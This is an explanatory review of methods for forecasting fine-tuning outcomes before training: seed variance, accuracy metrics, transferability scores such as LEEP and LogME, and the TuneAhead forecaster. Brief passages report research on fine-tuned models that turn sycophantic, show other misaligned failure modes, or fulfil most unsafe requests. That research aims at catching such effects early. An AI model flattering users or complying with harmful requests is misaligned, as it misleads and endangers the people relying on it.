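# Predicting the Effects of Fine-Tuning Before Running It

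## What is being predicted, and what may be known beforehand?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on new data, usually to improve its performance on a task or change how it behaves. Developers normally find out what a fine-tuning run does by carrying it out and testing the resulting model. Researchers have begun looking for ways to predict the result sooner, from evidence that requires fewer resources than the run.

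Suppose a hospital team wants to train a language model to answer clinical questions. It has ten candidate datasets but can train on only four. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical pool of ten runs in which four would succeed and six would fail. Picking four at random from such a pool would yield 1.6 successes on average, while a perfect forecaster would identify all four. The team may also care about more than the test score. A dataset that improves the model's answers could teach it to agree with whatever a patient already believes, and a test of clinical knowledge might never reveal this.

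### How fine-tuning works

A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It stores what it has learned in numerical weights called parameters (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Today's leading models have more than a trillion parameters, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post by the AI company Thinking Machines.

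Pre-training first sets these parameters using a huge collection of text. At each step, the training algorithm takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the text badly. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, and shifts the parameters a little that way. The learning rate controls the size of the shift, and an epoch is one full pass through the data. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained parameters with far less data. In an early case that Türkoğlu cites, supervised fine-tuning took about a seven-hundredth of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

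In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the dataset consists of prompts with example answers, and the model learns to produce those answers. Preference training uses comparisons instead. Its best-known simple form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Each training item is a prompt with two answers, one preferred and one rejected, and the loss for the item is

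−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

π(y⁺) is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred answer, π₀(y⁺) is the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it, and y⁻ is the rejected answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how close training keeps the model to the copy. At the start the model and the copy give the same probabilities, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more strongly than the copy does. Developers often add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from the rewards they receive. *WildTrace* (2026) notes that modern recipes typically combine all three methods.

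Any of these methods can adjust every parameter, which is full fine-tuning, or train only a small added set. The leading way to train a small added set is low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to the original to give W₀ + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and thin matrices of width 16 (the "rank"), LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A starts at random values and B at zero, so training begins with the pre-trained model unchanged. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind when a dataset exceeds what the thin matrices can store, and that its best learning rate is about ten times higher. A forecast for one method therefore may not hold for the other, even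 with the same model and data.

### The problem stated formally

A candidate run combines a target model M (the model before the fine-tuning), a dataset D and settings H, such as the learning rate, the number of epochs and the LoRA rank. In the notation of Luo and colleagues' *TuneAhead*, the training algorithm A turns these into a tuned model,

M′ = A(M, D, H),

and a test of M′ gives the outcome R. A forecaster F receives some cheaper description V of the candidate run and returns a forecast P = F(V). The aim is that P ≈ R. Turning the forecast into a decision is a separate step. The hospital team could train only where P exceeds some threshold, or simply take the four datasets with the highest forecasts.

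*A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) treats R as a random variable because training involves chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught a model to reason in Greek in three runs that differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial values of LoRA's matrix A and the order of the examples. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and they had spent several weeks building new datasets to fix what they thought was a data problem. The usual error bar, ±3.4 points for a test of this size, accounts only for chance in which questions the test contains.

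Results on other tasks also vary with the seed. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), accuracy on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points across five seeds (a variance of 12.83). No seed did consistently better than the rest, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by choosing a particular seed. The seed can also affect how safely a model behaves. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless instructions with five seeds and then gave it 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, it fulfilled 73% of them with one seed and 82% with another, though some of that gap comes from randomness in how the model words its answers.

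Seed noise puts a floor under the error of any forecast made before the run starts. Suppose a forecaster knew the exact average of the three Greek runs, 73.8. It would still miss them by 3.6 points in the typical case. Luo, Wang and Tang write the expected squared error of the best possible forecaster, after it has watched an amount c of training, as a sum:

L(c) = L_int + V_opt(c)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the forecaster saw the whole training run. The second is the uncertainty that shrinks as the forecaster sees more of the run. Much of the seed's influence belongs in the second term, because nobody can tell before the first step whether a run will be the one that ends at 68.7, but its loss may indicate this partway through training.

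A forecaster can also predict the average result of several training runs, which varies less than the result of one. *TuneAhead* grades forecasts against the average of three seeds, which removes part of the noise from R. This is a sensible way to compare datasets, but a team that trains only once should expect larger errors than the published figure suggests, because its result has not been averaged.

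### What the forecaster may look at

The description V can contain very different things, and the methods for forecasting differ mainly in which of them they use.

Forecasting from the data alone takes the least compute. A program can count the examples and measure their length and the share of duplicates. Properties of the data or the model that can be computed without training are called static features. A language model can also read the dataset. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) have one search through 1,000 training examples and rate how coherently they push towards a given kind of misbehaviour. The same data may affect two models differently, and a forecaster that looks only at the data cannot account for this. In Chen and colleagues' runs, however, the choice of dataset accounted for more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model did.

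With somewhat more compute, the forecaster can run the data through the target model without changing any parameters. This gives the loss on each example before training and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average the activations over a dataset, add that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and use the change in its answers as the forecast. They report that this takes about a fifth of the GPU time of fine-tuning.

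Past runs are harder to rank by how much work they take to obtain, because that depends on whether a laboratory has kept its records. If it has, it needs almost no further work, but otherwise it must do every run itself. The main *TuneAhead* forecaster uses data from more than 1,300 fine-tuned versions of one model. Past runs also provide the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs across all runs, regardless of dataset.

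A forecaster may also train a smaller model, called a proxy model, on the candidate data and assume that the target model will respond similarly. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses proxy models such as Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, to rank mixtures of training data for larger models.

The start of the real run is the evidence that takes the most compute to collect. *TuneAhead* uses a trial run of 100 steps and records how fast the loss falls and how steady the gradients are. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its forecasters the first 20% of a run, together with its settings, a description and excerpts of the training code. A fifth of a run is a lot of compute to spend on a forecast, though none of it is wasted if the team then continues the run. Many methods combine these kinds of evidence, and in one variant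 Zhao and colleagues add the records of related runs.

Only some of these methods work strictly before training. Reading the data, passing them through the target model and consulting old records involve no training on the candidate dataset. A proxy run does involve such training but leaves the target model unchanged. A forecast from the first steps comes after the run has begun, although Luo, Wang and Tang count the very early stages of training as "pre-hoc". For a forecast of accuracy, the distinction mostly affects how much computation the forecast takes. It matters more for dangerous behaviour, because Chen and colleagues want forecasts partly so that developers can revise the data before a misaligned model exists, and a trial run has already started to make one.

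### Forecasts, explanations and two kinds of outcome

Predicting the effects of fine-tuning is a different task from explaining a finished model. An auditor already knows what happened and can look for the cause by questioning the tuned model, examining its activations and tracing a bad answer back to the training examples behind it. A forecaster has to say before training which datasets, if any, will cause problems. A method that explains known failures well may also predict new ones, but it has to be tested on runs whose outcomes were not used to develop it.

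The predicted outcome can be a score or a behaviour. A score, such as accuracy or loss, measures something the developer set out to change. Behaviours such as flattery, deception or refusal are often side effects, so someone has to think of the behaviour before anyone can forecast it. Each question in Chen and colleagues' study concerns a model, a dataset and a failure mode. They test each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer, and sample 20 responses per question. The failure mode has "emerged" if the tuned model picks the misaligned answer significantly more often than the target model did, by a margin greater than harmless fine-tuning produces. The outcome is a yes or a no, and the forecast is a probability. A yes is only a proxy for how the model would act in open conversation.

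A single fine-tuning run can change a model's behaviour while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek model scored 77.2 before fine-tuning, and two of the three tuned versions scored within about a point of that. The original model never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 recorded traces, whereas all three tuned versions almost always did, including the one whose seed lowered accuracy by eight points. A forecast of "no change" would therefore have been nearly right about accuracy in two of the three versions and wrong about language in all of them. Behaviour is not always the steadier quantity, however, as Fraser and colleagues found a spread in harmful answers.

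### Measures of accuracy

For scores, the simplest measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. If four runs end at 50, 60, 70 and 80 points and the forecasts were 52, 58, 73 and 77, the forecasts are off by 2, 2, 3 and 3 points. The average squared error is 6.5, so the RMSE is about 2.5 points.

R² compares the squared misses with the spread of the outcomes. In the example, the squared misses add up to 26 and the squared distances of the outcomes from their average, 65, add up to 500, so R² = 1 − 26/500 = 0.95. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average every time. R² depends heavily on which runs are in the test. If the four runs had ended at 64, 65, 66 and 67 and the forecaster had missed by the same amounts, the RMSE would be unchanged but R² would be −4.2. When outcomes vary widely, R² can be high even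 though the errors are large. One simple baseline in *TuneAhead* reached an R² of 0.81 with an RMSE of 7.43 points, which would be too large an error for choosing between two decent datasets.

The hospital team needs the order of its datasets more than their exact scores. Rank correlation, usually in Spearman's version, measures how well the forecast order matches the true one. Spearman's version equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a run's forecast rank and its true rank, and n is the number of runs, with no ties. It is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If a forecaster swaps the best two of four datasets and ranks the others correctly, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. With ten datasets, swapping the fourth and fifth gives 0.99, but the team then misses one of the four datasets it should have trained on. Pearson's r uses the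 values instead of the ranks. A constant bias affects neither measure, so a forecaster that is always exactly ten points too high gets a perfect 1 on both.

Yes-or-no outcomes need other measures, such as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" run received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" run, with ties counting half, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average. Suppose five runs received forecast probabilities of flattery of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first and third produced a model that flatters. The forecaster ordered five of the six yes-no pairs correctly, missing only the pair with forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

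The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Lower is better. For the same five runs it is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01)/5 = 0.17. A forecaster that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25, which is easy to beat when the outcome is rare. About 22% of the cases in Chen and colleagues' test set are a yes, so a forecaster that predicted 0.22 every time would also score 0.17 there without looking at any dataset. Plain accuracy is even more misleading, because a forecaster that always predicted "no" would be right 78% of the time.

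Forecasts are well calibrated if the predicted probabilities match how often the behaviour occurs. If a forecaster gives ten runs a probability of 0.3 each, about three of them should show the behaviour. The person who always answers 0.22 is well calibrated on that test set but cannot tell one dataset from another, so the AUROC is 0.5. Forecasts can also rank datasets well but be poorly calibrated. Halving all five probabilities in the flattery example leaves the order and the AUROC of 0.83 unchanged, but worsens the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.22. The halved forecasts would work equally well for picking four datasets out of ten, but they would mislead a team that rejects any dataset with more than a 30% risk. The dataset rated 0.4, which did produce a flatterer, would now pass at 0.2.

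## Do embeddings show which model or dataset will transfer best?

The hospital team would probably start with the datasets that look most like clinical questions. Several forecasting methods turn this intuition into a calculation. They represent each task as an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar tasks lie close together, and predict that training on one task will help most with its nearest neighbours. Researchers call this help transfer. Suppose a model scores p_b after fine-tuning on task b alone, and p_ab if it trains on task a first. The relative transfer gain is

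g(a→b) = (p_ab − p_b) / p_b

The gain is negative if training on a makes the model worse at b. The same idea can guide the choice of a model, since the embedding of the task a model has already learned can represent that model. Comparing two embeddings takes almost no computation, so such a method could search thousands of candidates.

### Distances between tasks

An early version came from image recognition. Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, started from the observation that different tasks depend on different parts of a network. They passed the images of each task through one fixed network, which had already learned to classify a large collection of photographs called ImageNet, and retrained only its last layer. They then measured how much each parameter mattered, using the Fisher information:

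F_j = E[ (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w_j)² ]

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x, w_j is one parameter, and E is the average over the images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. F_j is large when a small change in w_j would alter the predictions a lot. The F_j values form the diagonal of a much larger matrix, whose other entries describe pairs of parameters. Achille and colleagues ignored those entries and averaged F_j within each group of related parameters, so every task gets a list of the same length, however many images or classes it has.

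To compare two tasks, they used a version of cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and is 0 when both point in the same direction. They tested it on 50 tasks of telling species apart, with a collection of "expert" networks that had each trained on particular tasks. Picking the expert with the nearest task gave an error 42.5% higher than the best expert's. Always using the general ImageNet network gave an error only 30.2% higher, so a team would have done better to ignore the distances. Achille and colleagues suggest that experts trained on very similar tasks may have been too simple to transfer well. They therefore corrected the distance:

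d_asym(a→b) = d(a, b) − α d(a, 0)

The 0 stands for the embedding of a trivial task, so the second term favours complex source tasks, and α (0.15 in the experiments) sets the strength of that preference. With this correction, the excess error fell to 10.0%. On a more varied set of tasks that also included clothing, choosing by the uncorrected distance did beat the general network (40.3% excess error against 75.7%). Similarity may therefore be more useful for finding the right broad domain than for choosing between close candidates within it.

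### Scoring a model on the new data

*LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) scores candidate models without embedding the task. The score, the Log Expected Empirical Prediction, measures how well the new labels can be inferred from a candidate's existing predictions. The candidate must be a classifier, but its classes can be unrelated to the new task.

The calculation begins by running every new example x_i through the candidate model θ, which gives a probability θ(x_i)_z to each of its own classes z. From these probabilities and the true labels, one then estimates P̂(y|z), the share of class z that goes with the new label y. Combining the two gives a simple classifier for the new task, and LEEP is the average log-probability that this classifier gives to the true labels:

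LEEP = (1/n) Σ_i log [ Σ_z P̂(y_i|z) θ(x_i)_z ]

Suppose the hospital wants to sort messages into "thanks" and "complaint", and has a model that sorts film reviews into "positive" and "negative". It tries four messages:

| Message | True label | Model's probability of "positive" | Model's probability of "negative" | Combined probability of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thanks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
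| 2 | thanks | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | complaint | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 4 | complaint | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The "positive" column sums to 2.0, of which 1.6 comes from thanks, so P̂(thanks|positive) = 0.8 and P̂(complaint|positive) = 0.2. The "negative" column also sums to 2.0, with 1.6 from complaints, so P̂(complaint|negative) = 0.8 and P̂(thanks|negative) = 0.2. For the first message, the combined probability of "thanks" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The natural logarithms of the four messages' combined probabilities average −0.39. A film model that answered 0.5 every time would score −0.69, and a perfect score would be 0. Swapping the names of the two film classes would not change the score, because P̂ would swap as well.

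Nguyen and colleagues tested LEEP on 200 tasks made from random subsets of an image collection, with between 2 and 100 classes each. Its correlation with accuracy after full fine-tuning was 0.94 for one model and 0.97 for another. Part of this correlation comes from the number of classes, since tasks with more classes are harder and also tend to get lower LEEP scores. When every task had five classes and only 50 images per class, the correlations fell to 0.76 and 0.40, though the smaller datasets may also explain part of the drop. Another test used LEEP to choose among nine models for a single task. LEEP predicted accuracy well when training changed only the last layer, but neither it nor the rival scores did when training changed the whole network.

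*LEEP* also computes P̂ and the final score from the same examples. *PACTran* (2022) argues that this makes LEEP behave more like an error on training data than an error on new data. If a model has 1,000 classes and there are only 250 new images, many of the images could each be matched to a different class, and the score would be good even if none of those matches held for other images.

You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, addressed this problem of overfitting and removed the need for the candidate model to be a classifier. They treat the model's activations for each example as features and ask how well a linear formula could predict the labels from them. The best-fitting formula would overfit, so they average over all possible formulas instead. They assume that the weights w follow a normal distribution with variance 1/α, and that the labels scatter around the prediction with variance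 1/β. The probability of the labels y given the features F is then

p(y|F) = ∫ p(w|α) p(y|F, w, β) dw

Statisticians call this quantity the evidence. Its logarithm has an exact form:

(n/2) log β + (D/2) log α − (n/2) log 2π − (β/2)‖Fm − y‖² − (α/2)‖m‖² − ½ log|A|

There are n examples and D features, A = αI + βFᵀF, and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀy is the vector of average weights. The ‖Fm − y‖² term lowers the score for poor predictions, the ‖m‖² term lowers it for large weights, and the log α and log|A| terms together lower it when the fit depends on setting the weights very precisely. The method chooses the α and β that maximize the score, which took at most three rounds of updating in practice, and divides that maximum by n. For a task with several classes, it treats each class as a separate 0-or-1 prediction and averages the results.

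Kaichao You and colleagues measured the accuracy of LogME's rankings with a weighted form of Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Across ten image models and nine datasets, τ was usually 0.7 or 0.8 and never much below 0.5. A τ of 0.5 corresponds to ordering about 75% of pairs correctly. LogME ranked language models of the time perfectly on three of seven tasks. In one image example, LogME took 50 seconds and fine-tuning took 161,000 seconds, but the fine-tuning figure includes a search over 49 combinations of settings, so LogME would be about 66 times faster than a single run.

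Later scores take a similar approach. *Occam's model* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) measures how easily training could separate the classes in a model's features, and reports rank correlations up to 32% higher than those of earlier methods. LogME uses the features from before fine-tuning, although fine-tuning changes them. It also needs class or numeric labels, which open-ended answers to patients do not have.

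### Task embeddings for language

Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to language in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on one of 33 source tasks and then again on a final task. They tested all pairs with several amounts of data, more than 3,000 combinations in total. Training on a suitable source first helped most when data for the final task was scarce. Within the same broad type of task, the best source improved results by an average of 5.4% with full data and 47.0% when the final task had only 1,000 examples.

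They then tried to predict the best source with two embeddings. TextEmb is the average of BERT's activations over all texts in a dataset, so it mostly reflects topic and style. TaskEmb uses the Fisher information, as Task2Vec does, but with the dataset's true labels and after fine-tuning BERT on the task. For each final task, Vu and colleagues ranked the 32 other tasks by the similarity of their embeddings and looked up where the true best source appeared. A random order would put it at about 16.5 on average. These are the average ranks when the source had all its data and the final task had 1,000 examples:

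| Type of final task | Ranking by size of source dataset | TextEmb | TaskEmb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and regression | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Question answering | 13.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Labelling words in a sentence | 20.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |

For question answering, a developer who tried the four or five sources the embeddings ranked highest would often have found the best one. For classification, the embeddings were only slightly better than picking the largest dataset, and when the source tasks also had just 1,000 examples, TaskEmb ranked the best one 11.6th on average. Both embeddings missed some surprising cases, such as DROP, a test of reasoning over paragraphs, which gained a great deal from training on parts of speech when data was scarce. TaskEmb saves a developer from trying all 32 sources, but it can't make a forecast without first fine-tuning on the final task.

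Follow-up work found smaller advantages. In *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning* (2024), embeddings based on fine-tuned weights ranked sources about 4 points better than random selection on a 100-point scale, and did poorly on multiple-choice and question-answering tasks. *Less is More* (Schulte, Hamborg and Akbik, 2024) instead made an existing selection method ten times faster by training small networks to approximate how fine-tuning on each source changes a model's embeddings. Across 12,000 pairs of tasks, the faster method's selections remained close to the best available.

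### Similar datasets in large language models

Apparent similarity was a poor guide to transfer in a recent test on a larger model. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, separately on nine datasets, using LoRA and 10,000 examples each time. They tested each model on ten tasks. They also used embeddings of the datasets' texts to measure how similar the datasets were in meaning and style.

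On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the original model scored 9.8%. After training on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 9.3%, even though MNLI was very similar to the math training data by these measures. Training on product reviews from the online shop Flipkart raised the score to 14.6%, although their style was very different from that of the math data. Training on code raised it to 19.2%, while Goat, a dataset of arithmetic exercises, raised it only to 13.4%.

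Krishna and colleagues attribute much of this to less visible properties of the data, such as answer length. Solutions in the code dataset are about as long as those in GSM8K, while Goat's are much shorter, and a fine-tuned model tends to keep its new answer length on other tasks. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established, because code differs from arithmetic in many other ways and the experiment did not vary length alone.

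The evidence on class distribution is stronger, because Krishna and colleagues changed it directly. When they raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart data from around 20% to 50%, the tuned model's accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. Accuracy fell even though the topic and style of the data had hardly changed and the new class split matched IMDB's. They suspect that the model had learned to treat long reviews as negative, since Flipkart's negative reviews are longer. The effect on a test of toxic language is unclear, because the rebalanced version scored 50.1% but the paper gives two different scores, 39.1% and 49.1%, for the model trained on the original reviews.

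Class distribution also makes gains in accuracy hard to interpret. Training on Amazon product reviews lowered accuracy on Flipkart from 63.6% to 40.0%, although both datasets consist of customer reviews, while training on toxic language raised it to 83.9%. A model that always answered "positive" would score about 81% on Flipkart, so a large gain there may come from the model favoring a different answer, with little improvement in how well it understands reviews.

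The third factor is linguistic. Models trained on reviews solved more word problems containing certain grammatical structures, such as closely linked clauses, and Krishna and colleagues argue that this explains the gains in mathematics. They proposed all three explanations after seeing the results and did not use them to predict new runs. But answer length and class balance are easy to measure before training, so a forecaster can include them alongside embeddings when learning from past runs.

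Another simple measurement, the perplexity of the training dataset, also did better than embeddings. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), it predicted improvement on a test better than the similarity between the dataset and the test did. Perplexity rises with the average loss per token, and datasets with low perplexity under the original model tended to produce larger gains. Unlike an embedding from a separate model, perplexity takes into account the model being fine-tuned. Similarity measured inside that model may also work better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, report correlations above 0.7 between a score based on internal features and changes in performance.

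Two tasks that rely on the same parts of a model can also interfere with each other. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares the 400 components that matter most for each of two tasks. Fine-tuning on the first task generally made the model worse at the second, and the decline was greater when the two sets overlapped more. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance, which suggests that changes to them caused some of the decline. High overlap would therefore be a warning sign for a team that wants to keep an existing skill.

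### Transfer in the two directions

Cosine similarity is symmetric, but transfer often is not. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, training on code raised the mathematics score by 9.4 points, while training on mathematics lowered the coding score by 1.05 points. A forecast based only on similarity would have to predict the same change in both cases. The best compromise would be a gain of about 4.2 points, which is off by about 5.2 points in each case.

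Some of this difference may come from the tests, since the original model solved fewer than 10% of the mathematics problems and had plenty of room to improve. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several families of models on one task in one language and tested them on other combinations of task and language, covering 11 languages and four benchmarks. The average effect was positive, but transfer was strongly asymmetric. When the task stayed the same and only the language changed, the size of the gain depended mainly on the language of the test. Scores for some languages and tasks improved after training on many different sources, while scores for others hardly improved.

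A forecaster could allow for this by adding two terms to the similarity:

g(a→b) ≈ s_a + r_b + c · sim(a, b)

Here s_a is how much source a usually helps, r_b is how readily task b improves, and c is the weight given to similarity. None of these studies fits this exact formula, but it separates two situations. A team with one fixed target task can ignore r_b, which is the same for every candidate dataset, so a symmetric similarity can still rank the candidates correctly. It will rank them wrongly if the closest dataset teaches little, as happened with the species experts in *Task2Vec*. Achille and colleagues corrected for this with a term like s_a, which uses the complexity of the source task as a rough estimate of how much it helps.

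LEEP and LogME don't assume that transfer is symmetric, because they score a particular model on a particular new dataset. Nguyen and colleagues argue that any measure of transfer should be asymmetric, since transferring from a hard task to an easy one differs from transferring from an easy task to a hard one.

### Choosing which model to fine-tune

A team may have its dataset already and need to choose a model. Larger models usually have lower perplexity on general text and also do better after fine-tuning, so perplexity might seem a natural guide. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, checked whether this still holds when all the models are the same size. They made 50 versions of a model with 1 billion parameters by varying the pre-training data and method, fine-tuned all of them, and asked which of two versions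 would do better. The 50 versions form 1,225 pairs, and guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the share of pairs that each measure ordered correctly:

| Measure taken before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Answering from supplied documents | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on filling in missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
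| Commonsense test, with an example in the prompt | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Supplied-documents test, with examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Memory test, with examples in the prompt | 44% | 45% | 47% |

Choosing by ordinary perplexity gave the wrong model in more than 60% of pairs, probably because the versions were trained differently. Some were trained to predict the next token, which is what ordinary perplexity measures, and others to fill in missing passages, which can be better preparation for fine-tuning. This result does not contradict the finding about perplexity in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, because that paper compared different training datasets for a given model.

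The test most like the final task was not always the best predictor. The supplied-documents test predicted answers from memory with 70% accuracy, while the memory test did slightly worse than guessing. Zeng and colleagues then trained a classifier on all five measures, and it was right 73% to 75% of the time on held-out models. Its accuracy was close to chance for the fifth of pairs with the most similar outcomes and about 90% for the fifth with the largest differences. When they used it to rank the models, the best one was always among the first seven or eight. A team could use this ranking to choose a shortlist to fine-tune, but could not rely on the top-ranked model alone.

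Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, wanted to predict the quality of open-ended answers. A model that has had only pre-training often cannot follow instructions well enough to write such answers, so their method, RuDE, tests whether it can recognise a good one. A stronger model writes an answer that meets every item on a checklist, and then a second answer of similar length that breaks between one and five of the items. The score is the share of pairs in which the model θ finds the good answer y⁺ more probable than the flawed answer y⁻:

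S(θ) = average of 1[ log P_θ(y⁺|x) > log P_θ(y⁻|x) ]

The bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues built 28,683 pairs in medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. They scored 16 models and compared the scores with how well each model's instruction-tuned version performed. The correlations were above 0.90, whereas MMLU, a common multiple-choice test of knowledge, correlated only weakly with performance on medical questions.

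These correlations are less useful for choosing between similar models. The 16 models range from 4 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, and larger models generally did better both before and after tuning, so size alone would account for some of the correlation. The models' developers had also tuned them with different data and methods. Some small models scored below the 50% expected from guessing (Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4%), so the score may partly reflect trouble with the test's format.

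Li and colleagues ran one controlled check of RuDE. They trained three models on medical questions with the same reinforcement learning method, and the final order matched the forecast. Qwen3-4B overtook the larger Qwen2.5-7B, which a forecast based on size would have missed. However, a random ordering of three models would be right one time in six, and these models' forecast scores were about ten points or more apart. The check does not establish whether RuDE can rank close candidates, a task on which Zeng and colleagues' predictors did little better than chance.

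## Can records of past fine-tuning runs predict the next one?

A laboratory that has fine-tuned a model many times can describe each finished run with a list of measurements, fit a formula that links the measurements to the final scores, and apply the formula to the next candidate run. The formula can combine many signals that predict poorly on their own, such as perplexity and answer length. But fitting it requires a large collection of finished runs, and its forecasts may fail on a run that doesn't resemble them.

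### How TuneAhead makes a forecast

TuneAhead, by Luo and colleagues, works this way. They made many versions of public instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly by taking between 500 and 25,000 examples, keeping only certain subjects, or corrupting up to 20% of the labels. They also had language models write new examples based on the originals. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, in more than 1,300 runs that differed in dataset, learning rate and batch size. They measured the outcome of each run as the fine-tuned model's accuracy on MMLU, averaged over three seeds.

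TuneAhead describes each run with 24 features. Fourteen are static, such as the number of examples, the variety of words and the ratio of answer length to prompt length. One of them, reference perplexity, measures how unfamiliar the text is to the target model:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ_n log p(x_n | x_<n) )

Here p(x_n | x_<n) is the probability the model assigns to token n given the tokens before it, and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

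The duplicate rate is the share of all pairs of examples that are nearly identical:

Dup = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{j<k} 1[ J(z_j, z_k) ≥ τ ]

The number of examples is n, and J is the number of distinct tokens that two examples share, divided by the number of distinct tokens that appear in either. The bracket is 1 when J reaches a threshold τ, such as 0.9. A program estimates the rate without comparing every pair.

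For the embedding outlier ratio, a small separate model turns each example into an embedding e_j. The ratio is the share of examples that lie unusually far from the average embedding μ:

EOR = (1/n) Σ_j 1[ ‖e_j − μ‖ > 3σ ], with σ² = (1/n) Σ_j ‖e_j − μ‖²

The other ten features come from the 100-step trial run, which uses the candidate's own settings. Besides the slope of the loss curve and the agreement between successive gradients, they include how far the parameters have moved and how much the model has already lost on an unrelated task. Loss stability is the variance of the loss over the T steps of the trial run:

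σ_L² = (1/T) Σ_t (L_t − L̄)²

L_t is the loss at step t and L̄ is the average loss. Luo and colleagues chose the 24 features from more than 50 candidates without using the test runs. They dropped features that hardly affected the forecast, shifted it in inconsistent directions, or repeated what another feature measured.

Gradient-boosted trees then turn the features into a forecast. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the duplicate rate exceeds 0.5, that sorts the runs into at most four groups. The first forecast for every run is simply the average score. The algorithm then looks for a tree whose groups separate the runs with forecasts that are too high from those with forecasts that are too low, and corrects each group a little. It repeats this on the remaining errors, up to 140 times:

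F_k(V) = F_{k−1}(V) + 0.05 · t_k(V)

V is the list of features, and t_k(V) is roughly the average remaining error in the group where tree k places the run. If the average score is 45 and a group of highly repetitive datasets averages 25, the first tree lowers that group's forecast by one point, to 44. Later trees lower it further and can split the group by other features.

The type of formula matters less than the features. A support vector regressor, which fits a smooth curve instead of trees, was about as accurate as the trees (an RMSE of 1.472 points against 1.470). However, a small neural network did much worse, with an RMSE of 4.172.

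### Accuracy and the value of the trial run

Luo and colleagues set aside 370 runs for testing. The table compares TuneAhead with simpler forecasters on MMLU:

| Forecaster | Evidence it uses | RMSE (points) | Forecasts within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated loss curve | Trial run | 7.43 | 32.8% |
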